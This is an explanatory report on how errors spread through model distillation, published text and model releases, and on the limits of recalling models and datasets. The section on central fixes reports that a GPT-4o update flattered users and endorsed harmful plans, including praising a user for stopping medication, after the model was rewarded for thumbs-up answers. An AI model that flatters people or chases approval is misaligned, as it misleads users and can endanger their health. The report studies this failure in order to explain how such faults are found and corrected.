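Suppose a model has two weights, $a$ and $b$, which both start at 0. Its output on number prompts is $a+b$, and its preference for cats is $b$. The teacher has $a=0$ and $b=1$, so its number output is 1. A student with the same starting point, trained only to match that output, changes both weights equally and ends at $a=b=0.5$, which gives it half of the teacher's preference for cats. If the student has a different base model, its number output might be $a-b$. Matching the teacher's output then gives $a=0.5$ and $b=-0.5$, so the student's preference for cats falls.

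Real models follow this rule less strictly. Tang and colleagues trained thousands of small student models on number lists and compared them with control students, whose lists came from a teacher with no preference. The table shows how often a student gave the teacher's preferred animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median rise among those students.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
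|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training text in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of the same model | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

These shares are all well above chance, so the effect doesn't require a shared base model, but it is usually tiny without one.

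#### How fragile is it?

Full fine-tuning can also pass on the preference, though Feng and colleagues found that it needs far more data than LoRA. Tang and colleagues got it to work in a small model. These results overturn the conclusion of Nief and colleagues, who found that the effect vanished with full fine-tuning and took it to be a by-product of LoRA.

Nief also found that the effect depended heavily on whether the student was given the same standing instruction in training and testing. In one setup, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the instructions matched and in 13% when the test had no instruction. The untrained model mentioned them in 9%.

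Some of the disagreement about which models are affected probably comes from how researchers measure the effect. Nief and colleagues saw no effect in Llama 3.1. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found consistent patterns in all five models they tested, including Llama 3.1, but they measured small changes in the probabilities of 30 possible answers. Such changes can make an answer more likely without making it the student's usual one.

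They also found that the student often moves towards something similar to the teacher's trait. A teacher that favoured emerald could raise the student's probability of answering "green" more than "emerald". In 678 of 900 cases, some other answer gained more probability than the teacher's own. A developer who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait could therefore miss a related change.

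#### Can filtering stop it?

Reading the training data is unlikely to reveal the preference, because much of the signal can be in how often each number appears across thousands of lists. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies. These lists still passed on 40–92% of the preference in the Pythia models but only 5–36% in OLMo, so in OLMo the order of the numbers or their relation to the prompt must matter more.

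A model can also pass on its preferences through ordinary prose. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers trained student models on a teacher model's paraphrases of unrelated text, after trying to filter out any trace of the teacher's preference. Of the five preferences tested, two passed on strongly, two weakly and one not at all.

A developer who knows what to look for may be able to remove the signal before it enters the training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the teacher's instruction acts much like a single direction added to its internal vectors, and that removing this direction from the process that produces the training data prevents the transfer.

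All of these experiments pass on preferences, and none tests whether a factual error, such as a wrong drug dose, would spread the same way. A student that shares the teacher's base model starts with all of that model's errors, so subliminal learning could only add errors the teacher picked up later, such as in fine-tuning. For factual errors, answers that state the error are probably a much bigger problem than subliminal learning.

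### Fixing the teacher before distilling it

If the developer fixes the teacher before training the student on its outputs, the fix can be more durable in the student than in the teacher. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) showed this for unlearning, where later fine-tuning often restores the removed knowledge.

The researchers trained a small model on equal amounts of English and Korean text and then tried to remove its Korean. For comparison, they trained an ideal model that had never seen Korean. They used the ideal model as a teacher for two students, the original bilingual model and a new model with random weights. Both students learned to give almost the same outputs as the teacher. They then fine-tuned all three models on Korean text.

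The original model relearned Korean quickly. The student that started with random weights had only the original model's outputs to learn from, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the ideal model did. So the original model must have kept much of its Korean in its weights, although its outputs no longer showed it.

A developer normally has no ideal model to use as a teacher. Lee and colleagues therefore applied three existing unlearning methods to the original model and distilled each resulting model into a randomly initialized one. These students relearned Korean much more slowly than the models that had only undergone unlearning, and in some cases almost as slowly as the ideal model. The same approach worked for removing multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. However, distillation doesn't make up for poor unlearning. One unlearning method left its teacher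 with 62% accuracy on the skills to keep and 6.8% on those to remove, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the best method, and its student was also less resistant to relearning.

#### What it costs

Training a student from random weights takes a lot of computing power. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the teacher's weights instead of replacing them:

$$\theta_\text{damaged} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_\text{unlearned} + \alpha\beta N.$$

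Here $\theta_\text{unlearned}$ is the set of weights after unlearning, $N$ is a set of random weights, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the amount of damage. With $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.1$, which the researchers used in several comparisons, each new weight is 40% of the old one plus 6% of a random one. The damaged model then trains on the undamaged model's outputs until it has recovered at least 95% of its performance on the skills to keep, or has gone through the training text once.

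More damage makes the removal more durable but takes longer to repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model that resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered text, with 60–80% of the computation. It also needed only 0.01% of the training text to be labeled as material to remove or keep, while filtering would have required labeling all of it.

The results were weaker on a more realistic task, removing knowledge useful for biological and cyber attacks from Gemma 2, a Google model with two billion weights. UNDO slowed relearning, but the model scored 4.88% lower on a general knowledge test, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much text as Google used to train the model.

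#### Why the order matters

A developer who distils a model before fixing an error in it has to repair both the teacher and the student. Fixing the teacher first may take only one repair, and people who later fine-tune the student are less likely to bring the error back. For developers who already plan to distil a model, fixing it beforehand adds little work.

The benefit depends on starting the student from fresh or heavily damaged weights. A student that starts from the uncorrected base model is like the bilingual model, which gave the right outputs but relearned Korean quickly.

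This is less certain to work for a single fact. The experiments removed whole languages and skills, whereas correcting a drug dose means replacing one answer with another. The new dose also has to come up during distillation. If none of the prompts concern the drug, the student may learn neither dose and guess when somebody asks.

### How long errors last in published text

A developer can retrain a distilled model, but once people have published a model's wrong answer, somebody has to find and correct each text that repeats it. This often takes years even on Wikipedia, whose edit history lets researchers measure how long errors last.

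For *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia*, Haohan Shi and colleagues went through 824,079 revisions of 900 English articles that had cited retracted papers. They counted a citation as corrected if editors had removed it or added a warning to the text. A flag in the reference list alone didn't count, because many readers never look there. By October 2024, editors had removed 464 of the 845 citations that needed correction and added a warning to 103. The other 278, about a third, were still uncorrected.

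To estimate how long corrections take, the researchers left out 83 citations that editors had dealt with before the retraction. They also accounted for citations that were still uncorrected, since counting only finished corrections would underestimate the delay. The median was 3.68 years overall, but it varied widely by field. It was 228 days in the physical sciences, 724 in the social sciences, 1,846 in the health sciences and 2,720 in the life sciences.

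Editors were faster to correct citations to open-access papers and citations that a program called RetractionBot had flagged. They were slower when the cited paper had many academic citations, possibly because they hesitate to challenge an authoritative source, although the study can't show why.

Anyone who copies Wikipedia to train a model also copies any errors editors haven't fixed. The study estimates that 67% of the problematic citations were still uncorrected after 1,000 days, so even a copy made nearly three years after a retraction would contain most of them.

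### A nonsense phrase in papers and models

The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" is meaningless, but it has appeared in about two dozen scientific papers and several AI models. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced its history in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*.

1. Someone digitised two papers from the 1950s that were printed in columns. The software read straight across the page and joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next.
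2. In 2017 and 2019, the phrase appeared in the English text of two Iranian papers. This was probably a separate mistake in translation, because the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot, and scanning electron microscopy is a common technique.
3. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, learned the phrase. Given snippets of the original papers, it consistently continued them with the nonsense term. The older models GPT-2 and BERT didn't, while the later GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 did.
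4. The phrase became more common in papers published in the 2020s. By April 2025, Google Scholar found it in 22.

The publishers' responses varied. According to Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds*, Springer Nature retracted one paper over several concerns, including its peer review and references. MDPI corrected another to say "scanning electron microscopy". Elsevier at first defended the phrase as a way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", but Snoswell and colleagues report that it later issued a correction.

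The phrase clearly got into both papers and models, but it's much less clear that it passed from models into papers. The tests prompted the models with text from the original papers, so they don't show that the models would use the phrase in a new manuscript. Most of the affected papers had authors from Iran, where the translation mistake could have happened again or authors could have copied it from one another. The retracted paper came out in 2022, and a chemist had flagged it by November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. If AI wrote the phrase in that paper, it must have been an earlier tool.

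Snoswell and colleagues think the models most likely learned the phrase from Common Crawl, a huge collection of web pages. They inferred this by comparing what is known about different models' training text. But GPT-3 was also far larger than GPT-2, so it might have memorized rare phrases better even if trained on the same text.

### References that don't exist

AI's role in spreading errors is clearer for invented references. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from three preprint servers and PubMed Central. Software looked up each reference's title in two large catalogues, then in Google Scholar if it found nothing.

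Some real references also fail such a check because of typing errors or gaps in the catalogues. The researchers therefore estimated the failure rate for the period before people widely used AI language models, and counted only the rise above it. The failure rate was fairly stable until late 2022 and increased most steeply from mid-2024. By August 2025, the excess was 0.27% of references in PubMed Central and between 0.21% and 1.91% on the preprint servers. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

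This method can't prove that AI invented any particular reference. But the timing is strong evidence, and so is the finding that papers whose wording suggests AI use contain more references that can't be found.

It is unclear exactly how common invented references are. In one study, the share of papers with at least one rose by 2 to 23 percentage points, depending on the collection. The audit of biomedical papers from early 2026 found invented references in only 0.36% of papers. The two studies used different methods, but both found a steep rise.

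Existing checks catch few of these references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of them get past the moderators of arXiv, the largest of the three preprint servers. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints to publication and found that 85% of the invented references were still in the journal versions. That figure may be somewhat too high if it includes real references that the software failed to match, since editors would have no reason to remove those.

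Some invented references now appear in Google Scholar, which creates entries for works it has found only in other papers' reference lists. A growing number of these entries lead to no publication. An author who searches for such a title may take the entry as proof that the paper exists. The study's check accepted a title if several papers had cited it, so it would have missed the invented references that were cited most often.

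### Has an error gone full circle?

For an error to pass from one model to another through published text, the first model has to produce it, people have to publish it, a developer has to train a new model on that text, and the new model has to repeat it. Neither case includes evidence of all four steps. For the invented references, there is good evidence of the first two. Zhao and colleagues expect future models to learn the references, since developers often train on open-access papers, but they didn't test this. For the nonsense phrase, there is good evidence that models learned the error from published text and can repeat it, but the error came from people and scanning software.

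Most invented references may also not survive another round of training. Models seem to forget many facts that appear only a few times in their training text, as the tests on famous retractions suggested, and a typical invented reference may appear in only one paper. References that authors copy from one another are more likely to survive.

A chatbot that searches the web can find an invented reference in a published paper and repeat it the same day, without being trained on the paper. This shorter loop seems more likely to cause trouble soon, although the study didn't measure it either.

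### Keeping errors out of the next training set

Developers can filter their training text, but they have to know what to look for. One program, the Problematic Paper Screener, searches 130 million articles a week for known warning signs, including "vegetative electron microscopy". Deleting every text that contains the phrase would also delete the articles explaining that it's nonsense, which are the ones a model most needs to learn from. It would be better to remove only the papers that use the phrase as if it were real.

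Most of the affected papers contain only a few invented references, so deleting whole papers would lose a lot of sound text. A developer could instead delete each reference that doesn't lead to an actual paper. An entry in a catalogue shouldn't be enough to keep a reference, because Google Scholar has listed papers that don't exist.

Another option is to compare citations from several models. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) checked 69,557 citations from ten models and found that requiring agreement between at least three of them raised accuracy from 16.5% to 95.6%. This works because different models rarely invent the same reference. It would work less well if they were all trained on publications containing the same invented references.

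Developers can also use a *dated snapshot*, a copy of a text collection as it stood on a particular day. A snapshot from before 2023 would contain few invented references, but it would lack every correction made since. Of the 845 problematic citations on Wikipedia, 608 were there before the cited paper was retracted, so an old enough snapshot would contain them with no warning. A developer who uses old text should check it against a current list of retractions. Even this wouldn't remove "vegetative electron microscopy", which was in published papers by 2017, because most of the papers containing it haven't been retracted.

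## Can a released model or dataset be recalled?

Developers can keep a known error out of their next model, but the current one keeps giving the wrong answer until someone fixes it or takes it out of use. Car and toy makers recall dangerous products. A hosted model is the easiest kind to recall because it runs on the provider's servers and users don't have to do anything.

### How fast a central fix can be

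In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the timeline:

- **Thursday 24 April:** OpenAI began releasing the update, finishing on Friday.
- **Sunday 27 April:** After two days of monitoring, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. Late that night OpenAI changed the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, which removed much of the problem.
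- **Monday 28 April:** OpenAI started restoring the previous version. This took about 24 hours.

OpenAI restored the old version of ChatGPT for free users overnight and was due to restore it for paying users later on Tuesday, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The episode lasted about five days, and the rollback took only one of them.

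OpenAI could have avoided the other four. Some of its expert testers had said before the release that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because the standard tests looked good, the small group of users who tried the update liked it, and none of the release checks tested for flattery. It later called this the wrong decision. In its early assessment, several changes that had each looked beneficial may have combined to cause the problem. One rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

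A rollback also requires an earlier version without the error. OpenAI had one because the flattery was new. If a model has given the wrong dose for a drug since its first release, every earlier version probably gives it too, so the provider has to edit or retrain the model instead.

Automated monitoring can help a provider find problems sooner. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that in June 2025 the company withdrew a version of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after releasing it, because its monitoring software had detected more content flags. But central control also spreads a provider's mistakes as efficiently as its corrections. On 10 January 2026, while adjusting how long GPT-5.2 thinks before answering, OpenAI accidentally reduced the time for users who had chosen the "Extended" setting. It reversed the change 25 days later, on 4 February.

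### What the rollback left behind

Restoring the old model did not correct the answers people had already received. Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users* describes a screenshot in which ChatGPT appeared to say it was "proud" of a user for deciding to come off their medication. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* reports that the update endorsed harmful and delusional statements. OpenAI published two blog posts about the problem, but its timeline mentions no attempt to contact people who had received such answers.

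A central fix can also miss people who reach the model by another route. Many businesses use OpenAI's models through its *API*, an interface that lets their own software send questions to the model. They can pin their software to a dated version, which stays the same until OpenAI shuts it down. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August and November 2024, are still available in December 2026. Both are older than the bad update, so a business that had pinned its software to one of them never had the flattery problem, but it wouldn't have received a good update either. To correct an error in a pinned version, the provider has to shut that version down or persuade customers to switch.

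OpenAI plans to shut down both versions on 14 January 2027. Its policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, three months for specialised ones and sometimes only two weeks for previews, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster action. It emails customers who are actively using a model it plans to retire. This is a large advantage over a journal, which can't tell who has a copy of a retracted paper.

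When OpenAI shuts down a base model, the fine-tuned versions on its servers shut down too, so the company can also withdraw these derived models. Their owners may have trouble replacing them. From 6 January 2027, eight days before the two GPT-4o versions close, even active customers won't be able to start new fine-tuning jobs on OpenAI's self-serve platform, so an owner who waits until the shutdown can't redo the fine-tuning there on a newer model.

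Users can also delay a withdrawal. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5, then brought it back because some paying users preferred it and wanted more time (OpenAI, 2026). It removed the model again on 13 February 2026. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business customers could keep using it in their custom chatbots until 3 April, and API users kept access after that. These were ordinary retirements, and OpenAI would presumably act faster on a dangerous fault. But they show that providers become reluctant to withdraw a model when people depend on it.

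### When the fix is attached to one product

Providers often correct a problem in the software around a model and leave the weights alone. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes several such measures for Claude. Besides training its models to treat political views evenly, the company adds instructions on neutrality to every conversation on Claude.ai, its own website. When someone there asks about voting, the site displays a banner linking to TurboVote, a nonpartisan source of voting information. Another company's app that uses Claude through the API doesn't automatically get the banner.

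This difference became an issue in the November 2026 US midterm elections. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* reported on a test of seven chatbots done for the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good. In October, 14% of the answers about voting logistics were wrong or outdated. The rate was one in three for Claude, one in four for Microsoft's Copilot and one in ten for ChatGPT. Anthropic said that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its developer interface. The nonprofit replied that the web interface had given similar results.

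If missing safeguards were the main cause of Claude's errors, the web interface should have done clearly better, so the reply counts against Anthropic's explanation. It isn't conclusive, because a banner can direct a voter to the right information even when the answer below it is wrong. A better test would put the same questions to both interfaces on the same day and record both the banners and the answers. In any case, people who use Claude through other companies' apps need correct answers too.

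The companies had given much the same explanation in 2024, when two of them told reporters after an earlier test of election answers through APIs that their consumer chatbots had better safeguards. Proof News' *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* describes a retest of four chatbots with six questions. Meta AI consistently linked to an official website, and Google's Gemini recommended a web search. ChatGPT and Claude never gave the links their developers had promised, which Anthropic attributed to "a couple of bugs".

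Some of their answers had improved, however. When asked whether someone could wear a MAGA hat to vote in Texas, GPT-4 had answered yes through the API, while the response on the ChatGPT website stated that the law prohibits wearing clothing that promotes a candidate near a polling place. Answers can therefore differ between interfaces, so a tester has to check the one people use.

*Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes defining a *model* as trained weights and an architecture, the structure that determines how the weights work together, and a *system* as the model plus other components, including an interface. A fix to one system doesn't correct others that use the same model. Regulators can run into this problem too. In 2023, Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT over the personal data used to train its model. OpenAI got the service reinstated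 by adding disclosures, but as Sun and colleagues point out, the data may have remained embedded in the model.

### Why nobody can switch off downloaded weights

A developer who releases a model's weights loses even these imperfect controls. Deleting the weights from a website prevents new downloads from that site but does not affect existing copies.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) says that the provider of a hosted model can monitor its use, limit or revoke access, update safeguards, investigate abuse and discontinue the model after release. None of this works on a downloaded copy. Whoever has the copy can compress it, remove its safety training, build it into another product and pass the result on without the developer finding out.

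*AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) warns that developers "will in effect be unable to decommission" systems that others build on released weights. The warning also covers leaked weights, so developers can recall a closed model only as long as its weights don't leak.

If a hospital software firm has fine-tuned a model that gives a wrong drug dose, it can go on selling its product even if the developer deletes the original model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says such products can also inherit security flaws from the base model.

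A licence could require users to install corrections, but that requirement would be hard to enforce. *An Ethical Highlighter for People-Centric Dataset Creation* (2020) describes MegaFace, a set of face photographs. The licences of 69% of the images prohibited commercial use, yet companies obtained the dataset.

#### Finding the error before release

The usual advice is to delay publishing a model's weights, because that step is irreversible. Barrett and colleagues recommend that developers of the most capable models first offer them only through controlled access, and publish the weights after enough time has passed without substantial harm. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, and Meta initially gave full access to its OPT-175B model only to researchers. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) also recommends staged release, because it lets developers and outside experts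 watch how people use a model at each stage.

Staged release should work well for faults that many users notice quickly. The flattery in GPT-4o became obvious within days, although OpenAI's tests had missed it. Staged release will do much less for an error in an obscure research finding, which may go unnoticed for years. The paper on two combined medicines in the first section was retracted six and a half years after it was published, and no developer would delay a full release that long.

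### Datasets that outlived their withdrawal

Datasets have the same problem, and it has been documented for longer. DukeMTMC contained footage recorded in 2014 by eight surveillance cameras on Duke University's campus, used without the consent of the people in it. It was taken down on 2 June 2019, after an investigation by outside researchers and an article in the *Financial Times*, according to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020). In the same year, Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M, a collection of about ten million photographs of some 100,000 people.

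In *Mitigating dataset harms requires stewardship* (2021), Kenny Peng, Arunesh Mathur and Arvind Narayanan analysed nearly 1,000 papers that cited either of these two datasets or a third face dataset, Labeled Faces in the Wild. The withdrawn datasets were still available through file-sharing sites and as *derivatives*, new datasets that other researchers had made from them. *Multimodal datasets* (2021), which summarises the findings, reports that researchers used withdrawn datasets hundreds of times in papers published months after the withdrawals.

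A researcher can download a derivative under a new name without learning that it contains withdrawn data. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* says that derivatives also lose the warnings and documentation that came with the originals. It discusses a proposal for independent organisations to look after datasets throughout their existence, but says they would be likely to struggle for funding and recognition because academics get more credit for new results than for maintenance.

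Weak evidence suggests that use eventually declines. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports that Peng and colleagues found 21 projects on the code-sharing site GitHub still using MS-Celeb-1M after its withdrawal. Its own search in December 2022 found four. That search used Google to look for the dataset's name together with the word "GitHub", after a search on GitHub itself had found no machine-learning system using any of the withdrawn datasets. Such a search would miss private projects and anything under another name, so the two counts may differ mainly because of the methods.

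#### LAION-5B

LAION-5B, a dataset from the German nonprofit LAION, was a list of more than five billion links to images on the web, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that it included over 1,000 links to confirmed images of child sexual abuse, and others to suspected ones. LAION took the dataset down, and in August 2024 it published a corrected version, Re-LAION-5B, which left out 2,236 links that matched lists from child protection organisations.

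The reissue let people with the old version correct it by comparing the two lists and deleting any links missing from the new one. Researchers could keep using the billions of unaffected links. A withdrawal alone offers no replacement, which probably tempts some people to keep the old copy. There is no count of how many people switched to the reissue.

It also did nothing for models already trained on the old list, which need to be recalled or repaired separately. Runway, which had released Stable Diffusion 1.5, removed the model from the hosting site Hugging Face in the same month, but another account there provides a copy.

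### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, is the most detailed law on the subject. It defines a *recall* as any measure to return an AI system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it once it is available to deployers, the organisations that use it. A *withdrawal* prevents a system still in the supply chain from reaching the market. Deleting a model from a download site therefore resembles a withdrawal, while switching off copies that hospitals already use would be a recall.

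Article 20 sets out the main duty, which covers *high-risk* systems, such as those for hiring or for some medical devices. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. It must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers. The Act requires high-risk systems to be appropriately accurate for their purpose, so a medical system that keeps giving wrong doses would probably trigger this duty, although an incorrect answer doesn't automatically do so.

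#### Who has to act after a model changes hands

The provider may be someone other than the company that trained the model. Anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The original provider generally still has to cooperate and supply information.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a general-purpose model, which can do many different tasks, becomes the provider of the modified model if the change takes more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less.

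The hospital software firm would therefore probably not become the provider of a general-purpose model. But if it sells its product as a high-risk medical system, it's the provider of that system and has to correct it, even though the error came from the base model. The duty falls on a company that can change the hospitals' software, but that company still has to find out about the error. The Act's corrective duty for high-risk systems doesn't require the base model's developer to trace every copy.

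#### Can the Commission recall a model?

Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules for these models began in August 2026. However, the Act defines a recall only for systems, so the boundary between models and systems that Sun and colleagues describe matters. It's unclear what a provider whose weights have been downloaded would have to do beyond deleting its own copies, publishing a warning and asking hosting sites to cooperate.

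The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to no later than 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. The current consolidated text gives the date from which Article 20 applies.

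The Act also leaves open what a provider must do after correcting faulty training data. Marino, Kurmanji and Lane (2025), in *Bridge the Gaps between Machine Unlearning and AI Regulation*, ask whether the provider of a high-risk system must then remove the data's influence from models already trained on it. They think lawmakers or courts should decide. If removal is required, unlearning could be a cheaper but less reliable way to comply than retraining.

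### Orders to delete models in the United States

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has in individual cases ordered companies to delete data and the models trained on it. Lawyers call this *algorithmic disgorgement* because the company has to give up what it gained from the data.

The best-known early case concerned Everalbum, the maker of a photo storage app. The FTC alleged that the company had misled people about its use of face recognition and kept the photos of users who had deactivated their accounts. A 2021 settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and any face recognition models it had developed with them. The FTC obtained similar terms in 2022 from WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over children's data from a weight-loss app. In 2023 it did the same with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over face recognition in its shops,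 and Rite Aid also had to tell third parties to delete the images and anything developed from them.

Naming the models in the order avoids a dispute over whether they are part of the data. Clearview AI, which built a face recognition system from up to three billion images, argued to privacy regulators that its algorithm was separate from its database and therefore neutral, according to Sun and colleagues.

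Little is publicly known about whether companies comply with deletion orders. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a sworn statement to the FTC. A false statement would carry legal risks, so a sworn one is better evidence than a press release, but it isn't the same as an inspection. A company can also overlook a backup or a derived model without lying.

These orders concern how a company obtained its data, and the FTC hasn't used them to correct wrong answers. They also depend on knowing which company holds the model. If Everalbum had published its model's weights, it could have deleted all its own copies and truthfully sworn that it had, while others kept using theirs.

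### What car recalls achieve

Car recalls have advantages that model recalls lack. Every car has an identification number and a registered owner. US manufacturers have to notify owners by post, and dealers normally do the repair for free. Even so, estimates from US government bodies in the 2010s suggested that between a quarter and a third of recalled cars never got the repair.

Recall completion rates tend to be higher for newer cars, whose owners are easier to trace and still visit a dealer. Available spare parts, convenient appointments and repeated notices that explain the danger clearly also help. Some repairs no longer require a visit. When Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023 over their driver-assistance software, it sent the fix to the cars over the internet. OpenAI restored GPT-4o in a similar way.

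| | Car | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a copy | A register lists owners | The provider has accounts for many users | Often unknown |
| How the fix arrives | A dealer or a software update | The provider changes its servers | Each holder has to install it |
| Cost to the user | Usually a visit to a dealer | Usually none | Testing, and perhaps new fine-tuning |
| Can the old version go on working? | Yes | Only if the provider allows it | Yes, indefinitely |

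Suppose the developer of a faulty model can contact 40% of the people who downloaded its weights (an invented figure), and 70% of those install the repair, about the rate for car recalls. Only 28% of the copies would be corrected. Even if everyone contacted installed the repair, 60% of the copies would remain faulty, so better notices can't make up for not knowing whom to notify. A record of each model's lineage would help developers know whom to contact.

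The 70% is probably too high as well, because a car owner gives up only an afternoon for a free repair, while the hospital software firm might have to redo and retest months of work. A closer comparison may be a study in which Avenell and colleagues emailed medical review authors about retracted trials. Of the 44 publications for which they received a reply, only seven had any published correction after a year.

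### Should governments be able to recall open-weight models?

Governments might still reduce a model's use even though they can't retrieve every copy. Many people get weights from a few large hosting sites or use them through a commercial service, and a regulator can find those companies. An order would also give companies a stronger reason to act than a release note does. A hospital software firm may put off an optional update for months, but not if selling the old version is illegal. The best argument for recall powers is that a recall could protect most patients even if some copies remained on private computers.

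The argument is much weaker for dangerous abilities, such as help with building weapons. The few people who want to misuse a model are the least likely to delete it, and one copy may be enough. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* therefore proposes keeping the most capable systems closed and less capable ones open. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) also recommends a tiered approach, in which a model's demonstrated safety and the risks of its use determine how openly its developer may release it. Both proposals put the main decision before release.

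Recalls would also hurt people who use open-weight models responsibly. They can run such a model privately, adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, and keep using it if a provider raises its prices or shuts down. Researchers can repeat an experiment years later on the same weights. A reliable recall would require either inspections of private computers or a remote off switch, which whoever controlled it could also use for other purposes. Either would destroy much of this independence.

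Withdrawing a model or dataset can also make its faults harder to study. *Multimodal datasets*, which audited an earlier LAION dataset and found serious problems, argues that closing datasets after such an audit is often a step backwards because it doesn't fix their faults. Large companies may go on using private datasets that have the same faults and that outsiders can't check.

A limited recall power seems better than either extreme. Regulators could order hosting sites and commercial services to stop offering a model version with a serious, demonstrated fault, and require the developer to publish a repaired one. Researchers could keep access to the old version to study it. Except in emergencies, businesses would get a fixed period to test the replacement, as OpenAI's API customers do when the company retires a model.

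Taking a whole model off the market over a single wrong fact, such as one drug dose, would usually be excessive. It would remove thousands of correct answers too, and the replacement might contain new errors. The correction is urgent for firms that use the model for prescribing, but someone who uses it to translate emails may never need it.

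## How could every model that needs a fix be found?

Car makers can trace recalled cars through a register of owners, but nobody keeps a similar register of a model's copies and everything people have made from it. Model owners record voluntarily which models theirs were made from, and researchers have developed ways to work out a model's ancestry when that record is missing.

### What a lineage record has to contain

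To support a correction, a record needs at least:

- An exact identifier for each version. A name isn't enough, because an owner can replace the files behind it. A *hash*, a short code that software computes from a file's contents, changes if even one weight does.
- The identifiers of the model's parents, the models its maker started from. With these, anyone can trace the ancestry one step at a time.
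- The training data, and any models that helped to produce it.
- The kind of derivation, because this determines which repair can work. Adding a weight difference may correct a fine-tuned version but can't correct a distilled model with a different structure.
- A contact who will still answer in a few years.

Owners easily overlook the models that helped produce the training data. *Which Models Are Our Models Built On?* (2026) traced 1,060 dependencies behind four language model releases. They include models that generated training text, filtered it or judged answers, any of which could pass on an error.

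### How complete are the records?

Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing models, lets owners name the model theirs was derived from, but doesn't require this or check it. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg mapped the declared relationships among 1.86 million models there in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025). One family, which began with a language model from IBM, had 147 members over five generations. Only 18 of the 146 derived models came directly from IBM's, so a notice to the owners of those 18 would have missed the other 128. Some other families were nearly 40 generations deep.

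In a deep family, one missing parent record cuts off every model below it. If 90% of owners named the right parent (an invented figure), a chain of five links would be complete 59% of the time and a chain of 40 links 1.5% of the time. The true families are probably deeper than the study found, since a missing link makes one deep family look like two shallower ones.

The real figure may be far below 90%. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face name a parent. Some of the others have no parent because their makers trained them from scratch, and it isn't clear how many.

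The two studies disagree about how many models have model cards, the pages on which owners describe their models. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 60% of models have no card, while Laufer and colleagues found cards for 67%. Part of the difference may come from what each study counts as a card, since the shortest one in Laufer and colleagues' study has 11 characters. Laufer and colleagues also found that a derived model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and that about 30% of derived models have cards whose wording suggests software wrote them.

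Even when a parent is known, the record often omits how the owner modified it. In *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026) examined 317,133 language models and found that more than half lacked this information. They trained software to predict the missing entries from each model's tags and configuration file, which most models need to run. This raised the number of chains they could trace from 31,795 to 131,788. The new entries are only predictions, though, and they don't identify a parent that the owner left out.

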